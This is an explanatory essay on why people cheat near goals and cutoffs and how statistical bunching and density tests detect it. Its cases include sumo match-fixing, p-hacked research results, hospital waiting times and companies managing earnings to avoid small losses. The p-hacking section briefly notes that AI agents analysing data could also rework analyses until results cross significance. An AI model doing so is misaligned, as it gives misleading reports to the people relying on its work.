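Outside cheating, people can be more motivated near success for reasons other than treating a goal as a reference point. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people will pay more to raise their chance of success from 80 to 90 percent than from 10 to 20 percent. Their experiments did not support a reference-point explanation, but suggest that people expect to feel better about a decision when success follows it, even if the decision did not cause the success. These findings may apply to cheating that only improves the odds, such as bribing one of several judges, but a false claim that nobody checks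 guarantees the reward.

### A lie is more believable when success was likely

People may lie more when honest success was likely, because others will believe them or because they can more easily keep thinking of themselves as honest. For example, few people would doubt a claim to have rolled at least a 3 with one die, but many would doubt a claim to have rolled five sixes at once.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Schild and colleagues describe an experiment by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond in which raising the chance of an honest win from 10 to 60 percent increased false reports by almost 30 percent. But Heck and others reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 participants and found no consistent relationship between the chance of an honest win and false reports. That chance was never above 50 percent in those studies, and it was 25 percent in ten of them.

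Schild and colleagues ran three studies with a reported total of 5,297 participants, although the samples they list add up to 5,301. In the first, 1,058 Americans each flipped a coin 15 times in private and reported the number of heads. The researchers randomly assigned each person a target of between five and twelve heads and paid a 75-cent bonus to those who reported at least that many. Participants also learned their exact chance of earning the bonus honestly.

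Nobody could see the flips, so the researchers estimated cheating from the group totals. If p is the chance of an honest win and C is the share of people who claimed to win, then

cheating rate = (C − p) / (1 − p).

The rate is the excess of claims over honest wins, divided by the share of people who should have missed. It is therefore an average over everyone who missed, whether by one head or by six. The last column below, calculated from coin-flip probabilities, shows how far short those people would have fallen on average.

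| Heads required | Chance of an honest win | Estimated cheating rate | Average shortfall after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8% | 29% | 4.6 heads |
| 11 | 5.9% | 42% | 3.7 heads |
| 10 | 15.1% | 35% | 3.0 heads |
| 9 | 30.4% | 50% | 2.5 heads |
| 8 | 50.0% | 34% | 2.1 heads |
| 7 | 69.6% | 64% | 1.8 heads |
| 6 | 84.9% | 48% | 1.5 heads |
| 5 | 94.1% | 36% | 1.4 heads |

The cheating rates tend to be higher when winning is more likely, but they vary irregularly, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .162). Schild and colleagues think the study was too small, which is plausible. The group that needed only five heads had 447 people, but only about 26 of them would be expected to miss. The test also checked for any difference among the eight rates, rather than for a rise as winning became more likely, so it was not especially good at detecting a trend.

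Their second study had 1,595 participants and compared only the twelve-head and seven-head requirements, which had produced the lowest and highest cheating rates in the first. This time the difference was clear. The estimated cheating rate was 25 percent with the twelve-head requirement, where honest success was very unlikely, and 53 percent with the seven-head requirement, where it was likely (p < .001). Because the study tested only these two requirements, it doesn't show that cheating rises steadily across the whole range.

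Schild and colleagues recognize a further problem with the coin studies. Lowering the requirement makes an honest win more likely, but it also means that people who miss need a smaller lie. The cost model from the start of this section leaves out believability, yet it also gives a higher cheating rate for seven heads (28 percent) than for twelve (6 percent). An earlier coin experiment by Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval, which found more cheating when winning was more likely, has the same problem.

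Schild and colleagues used meaningless strings of letters in their third study to separate likelihood from distance. The 2,648 British participants saw either two or 50 strings and wrote one down. The computer then displayed a string at random, and participants earned 40 pence if they reported a match. The chance of an honest match was 50 percent with two strings and 2 percent with 50. Because a string either matches or doesn't, no miss was closer than another. Even so, the cheating rate was 40 percent with two strings and 20 percent with 50, and the difference was again significant.

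The studies are good evidence that people cheat more when they were likely to succeed honestly, and not only because they need smaller lies. Distance from the goal may still matter. The results could also mean that people lie when success is easy to imagine. Someone who chose between two strings can easily picture having chosen the other one, which is harder with 50. Having only two strings made a match more believable, but it may also have made a miss feel closer.

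Schild and colleagues also measured a personality trait called Honesty-Humility, using a questionnaire given days before the second and third studies. People with lower scores cheated more. As honest success became more likely in the second study, the cheating rate rose from 32 to 68 percent in the lower-scoring half of participants and from 19 to 37 percent in the higher-scoring half. Schild and colleagues conclude that both groups were equally sensitive to the odds, since the rate roughly doubled in each. In percentage points, however, the increase was twice as large among the lower scorers.

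Believability explains less of the temptation of a near miss than these results might suggest. If nobody sees the coin flips, a claim of seven heads is as believable from someone who flipped two as from someone who flipped six. Believability explains more when other people know roughly how someone was doing. For example, a manager who has watched a salesperson's figures all month will readily believe a claim of one more sale, but not of 20 more.

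Near misses can also be common where success is likely, without one explaining the other. In the paid group of the anagram experiment, 53 percent of students reached nine words with the easiest set of letters and 6 percent with the hardest. Easy letters made success more believable and probably left more of the unsuccessful students one word short.

### Near the goal or near the last chance?

A salesperson who is one sale short on the last day of the quarter is both close to the target and almost out of time. *Cheating at the end to avoid regret* (Effron, Bryan and Murnighan, 2015) studied the effect of a last chance separately from closeness to a target. In combined data on more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat, the odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier. A cheating rate of 10 percent, for instance, would rise to about 25 percent at the end.

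*We're more likely to cheat when we think it's our last chance* (Fradera, 2015) describes one of the experiments, in which 847 people predicted the results of their own coin tosses. They tossed the coin in private and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction they reported. Some expected to make seven tosses and others thirteen.

By the seventh toss, everyone had already had six chances to cheat. People who expected six more tosses reported about as many correct predictions as chance would produce, while those who thought it was their last toss reported significantly more. The researchers then told this second group that there would be more tosses, and from the eighth toss onwards their reports looked honest again. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) explains that people who had used up their self-control, or grown used to cheating, would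 be expected to keep cheating.

A similar experiment compared people who expected seven tosses with people who expected ten. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End*, about two-thirds of the seven-toss group said they had predicted the last toss correctly. By the formula above, about a third of those who had guessed wrong must have lied. The researchers also paid people by the minute to review essays and secretly timed them. The reviewers billed for at least 25 percent more time than they had spent on the essay they believed was their last.

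Effron, Bryan and Murnighan think that people cheat at the end because they expect to regret passing up their last chance to make extra money. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the end effect, because it comes from a statistical analysis of possible intermediate steps and not from an experiment that changed how much regret people expected. The end effect may be limited to series of fewer than 20 opportunities to cheat.

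Near misses can't explain the coin results, because each prediction was either right or wrong. The last-chance effect can't easily explain the near-miss pattern in the anagram experiment, because students reported all their rounds together at the end.

Outside the laboratory, people with time left have another reason to wait. A salesperson with a week to go can try for an honest sale first and still cheat later if that fails. Waiting is most attractive to people just short of the target, because they have the best chance of reaching it honestly. Near misses could therefore lead to less cheating than large shortfalls early in the quarter, and more at the end. This reason to wait would not apply to the coin tosses, because each toss paid separately and honestly reporting a wrong guess meant giving up that 10 cents for good.

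### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time: the distance, the odds of honest success or the number of tries left. They can use the single-number dice game to vary the distance while keeping the odds fixed, and the string game to vary the odds without changing any numerical distance. In either game, they could also vary whether people believe they are playing their last round.

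In each column of the table below, one factor varies and the other two stay constant. People's true results are private except where noted.

| Explanation | Smaller shortfall | Honest success more likely | No more chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lies are easier to justify | More cheating | No change | No change |
| A near miss makes success easy to imagine | More cheating | More cheating, if likely success is easier to picture | No clear prediction |
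| Falling short feels like a loss | Less cheating, or no change if every miss hurts equally | No change, unless people come to expect success | More cheating, if a miss hurts only once it is final |
| Likely success makes a lie believable | No change, or more cheating if others know roughly how the person did | More cheating | No change |
| People expect to regret missing their last chance | No change | No change | More cheating |

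## When does a pile-up of results at a cutoff show cheating?

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only the reported results, so they look for a pile-up at the cutoff. In 1846 the statistician Adolphe Quetelet studied the heights of French men at conscription. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) describes his work as the first empirical study of corruption. The heights followed a bell curve except around 1.57 metres, the army's minimum. Too few men were recorded between 1.57 and about 1.60 metres, and too many below the minimum. It looks as though some men escaped service by measuring slightly too short, but we can't tell from the figures whether they bent their knees or bribed the person measuring them.

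To conclude that a pile-up came from cheating, researchers have to show that they have the right smooth baseline, that results moved across the cutoff instead of dropping out of the record, and that somebody broke a rule in moving them. Counting results helps to show the first two but hardly helps with the third.

### Estimating how many results moved

Consider an invented exam with a pass mark of 65, in which 100 pupils would get each mark if nobody treated the pass mark as special. An investigator who knows only the final marks can estimate how many scores moved in four steps:

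1. Count the pupils at each mark. For finer measurements, such as incomes, sort the results into narrow bins.
2. Set aside the marks close to the cutoff, here 63 to 66, because tampering may have distorted those counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts at all the other marks and extend it across the gap. In this exam the other counts are all 100, so the curve is a flat line at 100.
4. Compare the curve with the actual counts inside the gap.

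| Mark | Expected pupils | Observed pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 64 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 65 (pass) | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| 66 | 100 | 140 | +40 |

Eighty pupils are missing just below the pass mark, and there are 80 extra pupils just above it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a count that averages 100 will usually stay between about 80 and 120. The obvious conclusion is that 80 scores moved up. Without the cutoff, 200 pupils would have scored 63 or 64, so the share of near misses that moved is

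80 / 200 = 40 percent.

That doesn't make any particular pass suspicious. Of the 280 pupils who ended up with 65 or 66, 200 would have scored that anyway, so a script picked at random from the 280 would probably be an honest pass.

Economists call this a bunching estimator and first used it to study taxes. Chetty and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied it to Danish wage earners near the income where the top tax rate began. Above that income, workers kept about 30 percent less of each extra krone. The researchers sorted incomes into bins of 1,000 kroner, set aside those within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff, and fitted a flexible curve, a seventh-degree polynomial, to the rest. The excess at the cutoff was 81 percent of the number of people expected in one bin. Spread over the 15 bins set aside, that is only about 5 percent more people than expected,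 but it was far too much to be an error in the curve.

Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the reward changes, from notches, where its level jumps. The Danish tax cutoff was a kink, because a worker who earned one krone over it paid the higher rate only on that krone. A pass mark with an all-or-nothing reward is a notch. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, explain that a notch produces extra results on the favourable side of the cutoff and a shortage on the other. Researchers studying a pass mark can therefore compare the number of extra results with the number missing from the other side. If the two differ greatly, either the baseline is wrong or some results are missing from the data.

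The baseline can be wrong even when the numbers of missing and extra pupils match. Perhaps the invented exam had an easy two-mark question that most pupils at this level answered correctly, so that 63 and 64 would naturally have had 80 pupils each, and 65 and 66 would have had 120 each. Then only 40 of the 160 near misses moved, and the share falls from 40 to 25 percent. The missing and extra pupils still match, at 40 each. The counts outside the gap are the same in both versions, so curve fitting can't tell them apart. Dee and colleagues had to allow for similar spikes in the Regents scores caused by the table for converting raw marks into final ones.

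The main statistical objection to the method is that extending the curve into the gap relies on assumptions about its shape. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog raises the question of how credible this extension is, and mentions the criticism that researchers don't admit they are relying on such assumptions. In *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist and Newey (2017) argue that researchers cannot use a pile-up to measure how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, which is what tax researchers most want to know.

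It is easier to tell whether a pile-up is a response to a cutoff if the cutoff moves. The Danish government adjusted its tax bracket every year, and Chetty and colleagues found that the pile-up followed it closely rather than drifting with inflation or average wages, as a natural lump in the distribution of pay probably would have.

### Testing for a jump

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a different test, which doesn't require a gap. It uses results right up to the cutoff, but smooths the counts on each side separately and gives the most weight to the nearest bins. This produces two estimates of how common results are at the cutoff, one from below and one from above. Without manipulation they should be about equal. McCrary measures the jump as the difference between their logarithms:

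jump = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

If we use only the two marks on each side of the cutoff, the heights in the invented exam are 140 and 60, and the jump is ln(140/60), or about 0.85. A wider range would give a smaller jump because it would include marks that nobody had changed. The researcher then checks whether the jump is larger than chance would produce.

A jump is easier to establish than how many scores were moved, but it is less informative. If the school had lost 40 of the scripts marked 63 and 40 of those marked 64, the counts would be 60, 60, 100 and 100. McCrary's test would still find a jump, of about 0.51, although nobody's score had changed. The bunching estimator would distinguish lost scripts from moved scores, because it would find 80 pupils missing and no extra ones.

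de la Rosa and Niebuhr (2019), in *Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, used both methods on 189,598 quarterly earnings reports from American companies. By McCrary's test, reports were about twice as common just above zero profit as just below it. With the bunching estimator, they found 2,579 fewer small losses than expected and 2,202 more small profits. They suggest that some companies with small losses moved further into profit, while others reported a bigger loss to save income for later. A slightly wrong curve could also leave a difference of that size, and accounting researchers still dispute whether manipulation causes the jump at all.

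McCrary found a large jump in a setting where most of the manipulation is legal. In 35,052 recorded votes in the US House of Representatives between 1857 and 2004, bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. Representatives can see how their colleagues vote, so they can trade support on one bill for support on another. Bills likely to pass narrowly are also more likely to reach a vote. In elections to the House, where nobody can coordinate thousands of voters so precisely, McCrary found no significant jump.

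A test that finds no jump doesn't show that nobody cheated. Based on McCrary's election estimate, narrow Democratic wins could be anywhere from about 24 percent less common to 16 percent more common than narrow defeats. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 publications, and over 44 percent of them could not rule out an upward jump of 50 percent.

Cheating in both directions can be impossible to detect from a pile-up, even in a huge sample. McCrary imagines teachers whose marking decides which pupils must go to summer school. They fail some pupils who had just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed, because it would harm them. The totals on each side stay the same, so the number of pupils doesn't jump at the pass mark, and a bunching estimate would also be zero.

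### What the counts leave open

Even if the baseline is right and 80 scores did move, an investigator still doesn't know who moved them. Pupils might have copied answers, teachers might have marked generously, or a clerk might have altered the records. The investigator needs to know how the exam was run to narrow this down. In New York, for example, only the graders had the conversion tables, so students could not aim for an exact score.

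The Danish pile-up suggests that the people in a pile-up may not be to blame for it. It was very large among schoolteachers and absent in the military. Chetty and colleagues argue that part of it arises because unions and employers design jobs that pay up to the tax cutoff. Someone who takes such a job may end up in the pile-up without thinking about the top tax rate.

Hardly any of the Danish workers were cheating, either. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, and an earlier study of audited returns had found almost no evasion in wage earnings. Yet the pile-up in wages alone was nearly as large as the one in taxable income. Legal pension contributions accounted for only a small part of the pile-up in taxable income.

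The counts are least useful for showing whether people cheat more after a near miss, because researchers assume much of the answer when they draw the baseline. They fit the curve to all the marks outside the gap, which treats those marks as untouched. Suppose 110 pupils truly scored each mark from 55 to 62, and teachers raised 10 pupils from each mark to passing scores, spreading them thinly across those scores. The file would show 100 pupils at each mark from 55 to 62, and the investigator would take that as normal. The estimated cheating rate far from the cutoff would be zero regardless of what the teachers had done there.

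Different cheating rates within the gap can produce the same counts. In the simplest version of the invented exam, graders lift 40 percent of the pupils on 63 and 40 percent of those on 64 over the pass mark. That leaves 60 pupils on each of 63 and 64, and 140 on each of 65 and 66. The counts would be the same if graders instead gave one or two marks to 80 of the pupils on 64, who then passed, and one mark to 40 of those on 63, who still failed. The share lifted over the pass mark would then be 80 percent for pupils one mark short and zero for pupils two marks short.

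### Sumo wrestlers with seven wins

Professional sumo in Japan is a good test of how much other evidence can add to a pile-up, because police later found direct proof of cheating. Wrestlers in the top ranks fight 15 bouts in a tournament, and they rise in the rankings if they win at least eight and fall otherwise. Duggan and Levitt calculate that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win, and that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year.

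"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" examined almost every top-rank bout from January 1989 to January 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 percent with seven and 26.0 percent with eight. This baseline comes from simple probability, so it doesn't depend on a choice of curve.

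On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If fixing explained the whole excess, about half of these bouts must have been fixed, because fixing a bout between evenly matched wrestlers raises the agreed winner's chance from 50 to 100 percent. But a wrestler with seven wins has a much stronger reason to try hard than an opponent who already has eight, and effort alone might produce the same pattern. The excess grew from nothing on day 11 to about 15 points on day 14, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since both effort and fixing should increase as the last day approaches.

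The return matches are much harder to explain by effort. Duggan and Levitt found that wrestlers who won when they needed an eighth win lost more often than expected the next time they met the same opponent. Their results returned to normal in the meeting after that. A wrestler who won by trying harder has no reason to do unusually badly in the next match, and if anything his win suggests he is the stronger of the two. The reversal makes sense if he had promised to lose the next match in return for the win.

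Other patterns also suggest fixing:

- The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. An eighth win was worth just as much then, so wrestlers had the same reason to try hard, though three tournaments are a small sample.
- Wrestlers who needed the win did worse in the last year of their careers, when they had less time left to return a favour.
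- Two former wrestlers had publicly accused some colleagues of fixing and described others as clean. The accused were extremely successful when they needed the eighth win, while those described as clean did no better than in their other bouts.

A tired or injured wrestler might also do worse at the end of his career, so that pattern alone would be weak evidence of fixing, but combined with the return matches it is strong evidence.

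The Japan Sumo Association had long denied the allegations, but in 2011 police investigating a gambling scandal found text messages that proved wrestlers had fixed bouts. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, analysed about 390,000 bouts from 1988 to 2012 and found that the wrestlers punished after the scandal had, on average, the most suspicious results. This is a valuable check on the statistical method because the messages were independent of the win counts. Hori and Iwamoto detected no fixing from May 2011 onwards, but they had little more than a year of later bouts to examine.

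Hori and Iwamoto found no sign of fixing in the lower divisions in any period. They expected this, because wrestlers there have little to gain from a deal. But the comparison doesn't separate fixing from effort very well, because a wrestler with little to gain from a win also has less reason to try hard.

Sumo provides strong evidence of cheating at a cutoff but little evidence of how distance from the cutoff affects cheating. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins can still reach the cutoff of eight, but one with six can't, even by fixing his bout. The higher rate of cheating among wrestlers one win short may therefore be due to opportunity alone. Each fixed bout also involves a second wrestler, who loses on purpose and may have reached his own eighth win days earlier.

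### Published results just below 0.05

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and significant results are easier to publish. Published p-values pile up just below 0.05. Some researchers may have p-hacked, which means changing the analysis until the result crosses the cutoff, for example by dropping awkward observations or trying other control variables. AI agents that analyse data could do this too. But the pile-up could also arise because authors and journals discard studies that miss the cutoff.

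Suppose 100 studies finish in each narrow band of p-values. If authors and journals discard 40 percent of the studies above 0.05, each band above the cutoff will have 60 published studies and each band below it will have 100. If researchers instead rework 40 percent of the near misses until they fall just below the cutoff, the bands just above it will have 60 studies and those just below will have 140. A density test would detect a jump in both cases. Only the reworking creates extra significant results, but someone who sees only published studies doesn't know how many there would have been without it.

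Brodeur, Lé and colleagues tried to distinguish cheating from selective publication in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), using about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25, and too many just below 0.05. They reasoned that journals that favor strong results should prefer a p-value of 0.15 to one of 0.50, so selective publication should not cause a shortage between 0.10 and 0.25. They estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the just-significant results had come from that range. The reasoning fails if journals prefer a clear finding of no effect to an ambiguous one, which seems plausible.

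In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 journals and found that the pile-up at the significance cutoff varied greatly between research methods. It was worst in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that estimates cause and effect without an experiment and leaves researchers many choices. It was much smaller in randomized experiments. P-hacking could explain this difference, because researchers with more choices have more chances to reach significance. Another possible explanation is that journals insist more firmly on significant results from some methods than from others.

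Rounding alone can create a pile-up. Economists often round an estimate and its standard error to two or three decimal places, and other researchers divide the first by the second to recover the test statistic. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives exactly 2, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, but the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 1 to 5. Kranz and Pütz (2022) corrected for this in a comment on *Methods Matter*. After the correction, the evidence of p-hacking at the 0.05 cutoff remained for instrumental variables but disappeared for difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in two groups.

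*Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) looked at papers as researchers first submitted them to a journal. The pile-up was already there, and peer review changed it very little, so this journal's editors and reviewers were largely not responsible for it. But selection may still have contributed, because researchers may not have submitted their disappointing studies.

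One way to limit p-hacking is to make researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 tests from randomized experiments. Registering a study in advance made little difference by itself, but studies with a detailed plan for the analysis showed fewer signs of p-hacking. Researchers who wrote such plans may have been more careful to begin with, so this is only suggestive evidence that the plans helped.

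P-hacking seems to explain part of the pile-up, especially in research with many defensible ways to analyse the data, but it may not always be cheating. A researcher who tries ten analyses and reports only the one that worked has misled readers, but one who honestly thinks the tenth analysis is the best may have broken no rule.

### Four hours in an emergency department

In the 2000s, the British government told hospitals in England to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Waiting times soon piled up just below four hours. One possible explanation is that staff were writing down false times.

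In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found evidence of real changes in care. They estimated what waiting times would have been without the target, and concluded that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and treatment and admitted more patients to hospital. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 percent. Falsifying recorded times wouldn't reduce deaths, so if that estimate is right, much of the pile-up must reflect faster care.

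The fall in deaths is less certain than the pile-up, because Gruber and colleagues had to estimate how many patients would have died without the target. The fall also doesn't show that every recorded time was true, since a hospital can make real improvements and still record some false times.

Some of the changes are neither clearly cheating nor clearly improvements. Admitting a patient to a ward stops the four-hour clock. If a doctor admits someone at three hours and 50 minutes who would otherwise have gone home at four and a half hours, the hospital has met the target within the rules, perhaps without helping the patient. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the shorter waits, not the additional admissions, probably saved the lives.

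### Evidence that would point to cheating

Cheating is a more convincing explanation for a pile-up if the pile-up shrinks when a reform takes away the opportunity to cheat but leaves the reward in place. If teachers at other schools start marking the scripts, pupils still want to pass as much as before, so a pile-up caused by extra study should remain. In New York, manipulation fell by about 80 percent after schools had to stop re-scoring near misses, and it disappeared once teachers from other schools did the marking. The second change is better evidence against the graders, because a ban on re-scoring also prevents honest corrections.

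Researchers can also compare the results with those of people who have no cutoff. If pupils elsewhere sit the same exam but nothing depends on reaching 65, researchers can use their marks as a baseline instead of estimating one. A lump caused by an easy two-mark question would appear in both groups. The comparison can show that the cutoff causes the pile-up, but it can't distinguish cheating from effort, because people may also work harder to reach a cutoff.

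A later reversal does that better, as the sumo return matches show. It is useful wherever people reach a cutoff now by making their later results worse. For instance, a company that books next year's sales early to avoid a loss will have fewer sales to report next year. The reversal alone doesn't prove that the company broke a rule, because it could have persuaded customers to buy early with an honest discount. There would also be no reversal if someone had invented the result and never had to make up for it later.

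For exams, the most direct evidence is an independent re-score. An outside examiner could re-mark all 400 scripts that scored 63 to 66 without seeing the original marks. Examiners often disagree by a mark or two, so some scripts would cross the pass mark in each direction by chance. But if 90 passes became fails and only 10 fails became passes, about 80 of the original passes were probably undeserved. If the teachers had only corrected honest mistakes, most of those 80 passes would stand. Re-scoring would not catch pupils who copied correct answers, because their scripts would still deserve the marks.

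Re-scoring can also show how cheating varies with distance below the pass mark, which the counts can't. If the examiner marked every script in the school, each pupil would have an independent mark as well as an official one. Researchers could then work out what share of the pupils who deserved 64 had received a pass, and compare it with the share among those who deserved 60 or 50.

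## Do companies adjust their earnings to avoid a small loss?

De la Rosa and Niebuhr found far fewer small losses than small profits in American companies' quarterly reports. False accounts could explain the difference, but so could cautious or generous accounting estimates, a well-timed sale, or the way researchers sort the data.

*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) defines earnings management as managers' strategic use of discretion to influence the profit they report. Much of this discretion is legal, so a company that avoids a loss this way has not necessarily cheated.

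### How to turn a loss into a profit

Suppose a manufacturer is heading for a $200,000 loss and its managers want to report a $100,000 profit. They would need to raise its reported earnings by $300,000.

Managers could turn a small loss into a small profit by adjusting the company's accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or expenses at a different time from the cash. Suppose customers owe the company $20 million and the managers expect 5 percent of that to go unpaid, so they have recorded an expense of $1 million. If they lower the estimate to 3.5 percent, the expense falls to $700,000 and a $200,000 loss becomes a $100,000 profit, though no cash has changed hands. If 5 percent of the debts do go unpaid, the company will have to record the other $300,000 as an expense later.

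Whether this is cheating depends on what the managers believed. Accounting rules require an estimate, and honest people can disagree about the right one. A manager who picks the lowest defensible figure because it produces a profit is using permitted discretion, though perhaps to give a misleading impression. If the manager knows that 5 percent of the debts are bad and writes 3.5 percent, that is misreporting, even though the published profit is the same in both cases.

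The managers could instead change how they run the business, which researchers call real earnings management. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, describes several methods, and each of these could raise the $300,000:

- **Discounts:** The company's product costs $70 to make and normally sells for $100. In December the company offers it to dealers for $85 and sells 20,000 extra units, making $15 on each. If the dealers would otherwise have bought those units in January at full price, next year's profit falls by $600,000.
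- **Overproduction:** The factory has fixed costs of $6.3 million a year and sells 300,000 units. If it makes exactly that many, each unit carries $21 of the fixed costs. If it makes 315,000, each carries only $20, so the units sold account for $6 million and the other $300,000 stays on the books as part of the value of unsold stock. Profit rises, although the company has sold nothing more and has 15,000 surplus units to store.
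- **Spending cuts:** The company postpones $300,000 of advertising, research or staff training.

These decisions are normally legal. Roychowdhury notes that an earlier study of cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) listed none over pricing, production or discretionary spending. But they can harm the company more than an optimistic estimate does. The bad-debt estimate only moves an expense from one year to another, while the discount costs the company $300,000 for good.

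To avoid a near miss, managers can cut prices or raise production, but only before the year ends, when they have to guess how far short they will fall. They can settle many accounting estimates afterwards, when they know the shortfall.

### Zero, last year's profit and the forecast

In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) compared many companies' annual results with a smooth distribution. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. They also found fewer small falls in profit from the previous year and more small rises, so last year's result seems to act as a second cutoff.

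Degeorge and colleagues added a third cutoff, the profit that financial analysts had forecast. In quarterly results from 1974 to 1996, they found pile-ups at all three cutoffs, and zero mattered most. Companies that landed just above a cutoff later performed worse than a comparison group. Borrowing from next year's profit would cause this reversal, but the result doesn't show whether any borrowing was legal.

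A cutoff can influence managers even if few people care about it directly. Degeorge and colleagues imagine an executive who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her board judges managers by whether they make a profit. If it does, there is a 40 percent chance that it would fire her for a small loss. Her overall risk of being fired for a small loss is therefore 10 percent, which may be enough to make her avoid one.

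Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts anticipate that companies will manage their earnings to avoid small losses. Degeorge and colleagues even suggest that a slightly inflated profit can be informative, because managers would not move profit from next year into this one unless they expected next year to be good enough to absorb the reduction.

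### Looking for the adjustments

If managers adjust accruals to turn small losses into small profits, accruals should raise earnings more at companies with small profits than at companies with small losses. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, looked for this difference in American data from 1988 to 2000. They estimated each company's normal accruals from its sales, its equipment and its accruals the year before, and treated the rest as discretionary.

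Companies with small profits had unusually high discretionary accruals, but so did companies with small losses. The pile-up just above zero was also no smaller when Dechow and colleagues looked only at companies whose discretionary accruals had reduced their profit, and so can't have lifted them over zero.

However, the test may have been too weak to detect small adjustments. The researchers' best model explained only about 20 percent of the variation in accruals. It tended to flag companies that the SEC had accused of inflating their profits, but those were extreme cases. A company just short of zero may need to raise its earnings by only a few tenths of a percent of its assets. *Kinked accounting?* (Chardonnens and Wallmeier, 2024) argues that models of this kind are too imprecise to detect adjustments that small.

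Roychowdhury looked for real earnings management instead, using 21,758 annual results from American companies between 1987 and 2001. He treated 503 of them as suspect because they showed a profit of less than 0.5 percent of the company's assets. For each industry and year, he estimated the normal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending for a company with a given level of sales. He then compared the suspect companies with the rest, and separately with companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5 percent of assets.

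| Suspect companies' gap, as a percentage of assets | Compared with all others | Compared with others near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | 2.0 lower | 1.7 lower |
| Discretionary spending | 5.9 lower | 1.8 lower |
| Production costs | 5.0 higher | 2.8 higher |

Discounts, overproduction and spending cuts would produce this pattern. Discounts and overproduction raise production costs relative to sales and reduce cash flow. Spending cuts save cash, but apparently not enough to offset that reduction.

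Production costs were most abnormal among companies with earnings just above zero, and earnings management explains this better than weak demand does. Weak demand could also lead a company to cut prices and build up unsold stock, but companies that made losses presumably had even weaker demand, and their production costs were less abnormal.

The spending gap, 1.8 percent of assets, is larger than we would expect if these companies had been heading for only small losses. If the whole gap came from deliberate cuts, the average suspect company would have lost more than 1 percent of its assets without them. That is far more than the small losses missing from the range just below zero. So either some managers made up large shortfalls, or part of the gap reflects companies that always spend little.

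Dechow and colleagues point out that a clear goal such as making a profit can also motivate employees to work harder, which would lead some companies to make a small profit instead of a small loss without adjusting their earnings.

### Does dividing by size create the jump?

Because a $1 million loss matters far more to a small firm than to a multinational, researchers usually divide a company's profit by its size, often measured by its market value, before sorting the results into intervals. In papers published in 2005 and 2009, Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that the jump at zero was much more likely to come from this scaling and the choice of which companies to include than from earnings management.

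Their objection is easiest to see with shares. Suppose 100 companies earn one cent a share and another 100 lose one cent a share. Investors pay more for the profitable companies, whose shares cost $4, while shares in the others cost $1.25. Dividing by the price gives

0.01 / 4.00 = 0.25 percent

−0.01 / 1.25 = −0.8 percent.

If the researcher uses intervals of 0.5 percent, all 100 profitable companies fall into the first interval above zero. The first interval below zero is empty, because the loss-making companies are all in the next interval down. The chart therefore jumps from 0 companies just below zero to 100 just above it, although equal numbers of companies made a one-cent profit and a one-cent loss.

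Durtschi and Easton supported this argument by showing that the jump disappeared when they used profits in dollars or profits per share. In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that the jump disappeared because Durtschi and Easton had used intervals of $100,000 for companies of every size. Burgstahler and Chuk divided about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by market value and used wider intervals for larger companies.

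| Companies by market value | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Interval that Burgstahler and Chuk used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $7.5 million | 1.33% | $20,000 |
| Second quarter | $50.1 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| Third quarter | $235.2 million | 0.04% | $500,000 |
| Largest quarter | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | $2.5 million |

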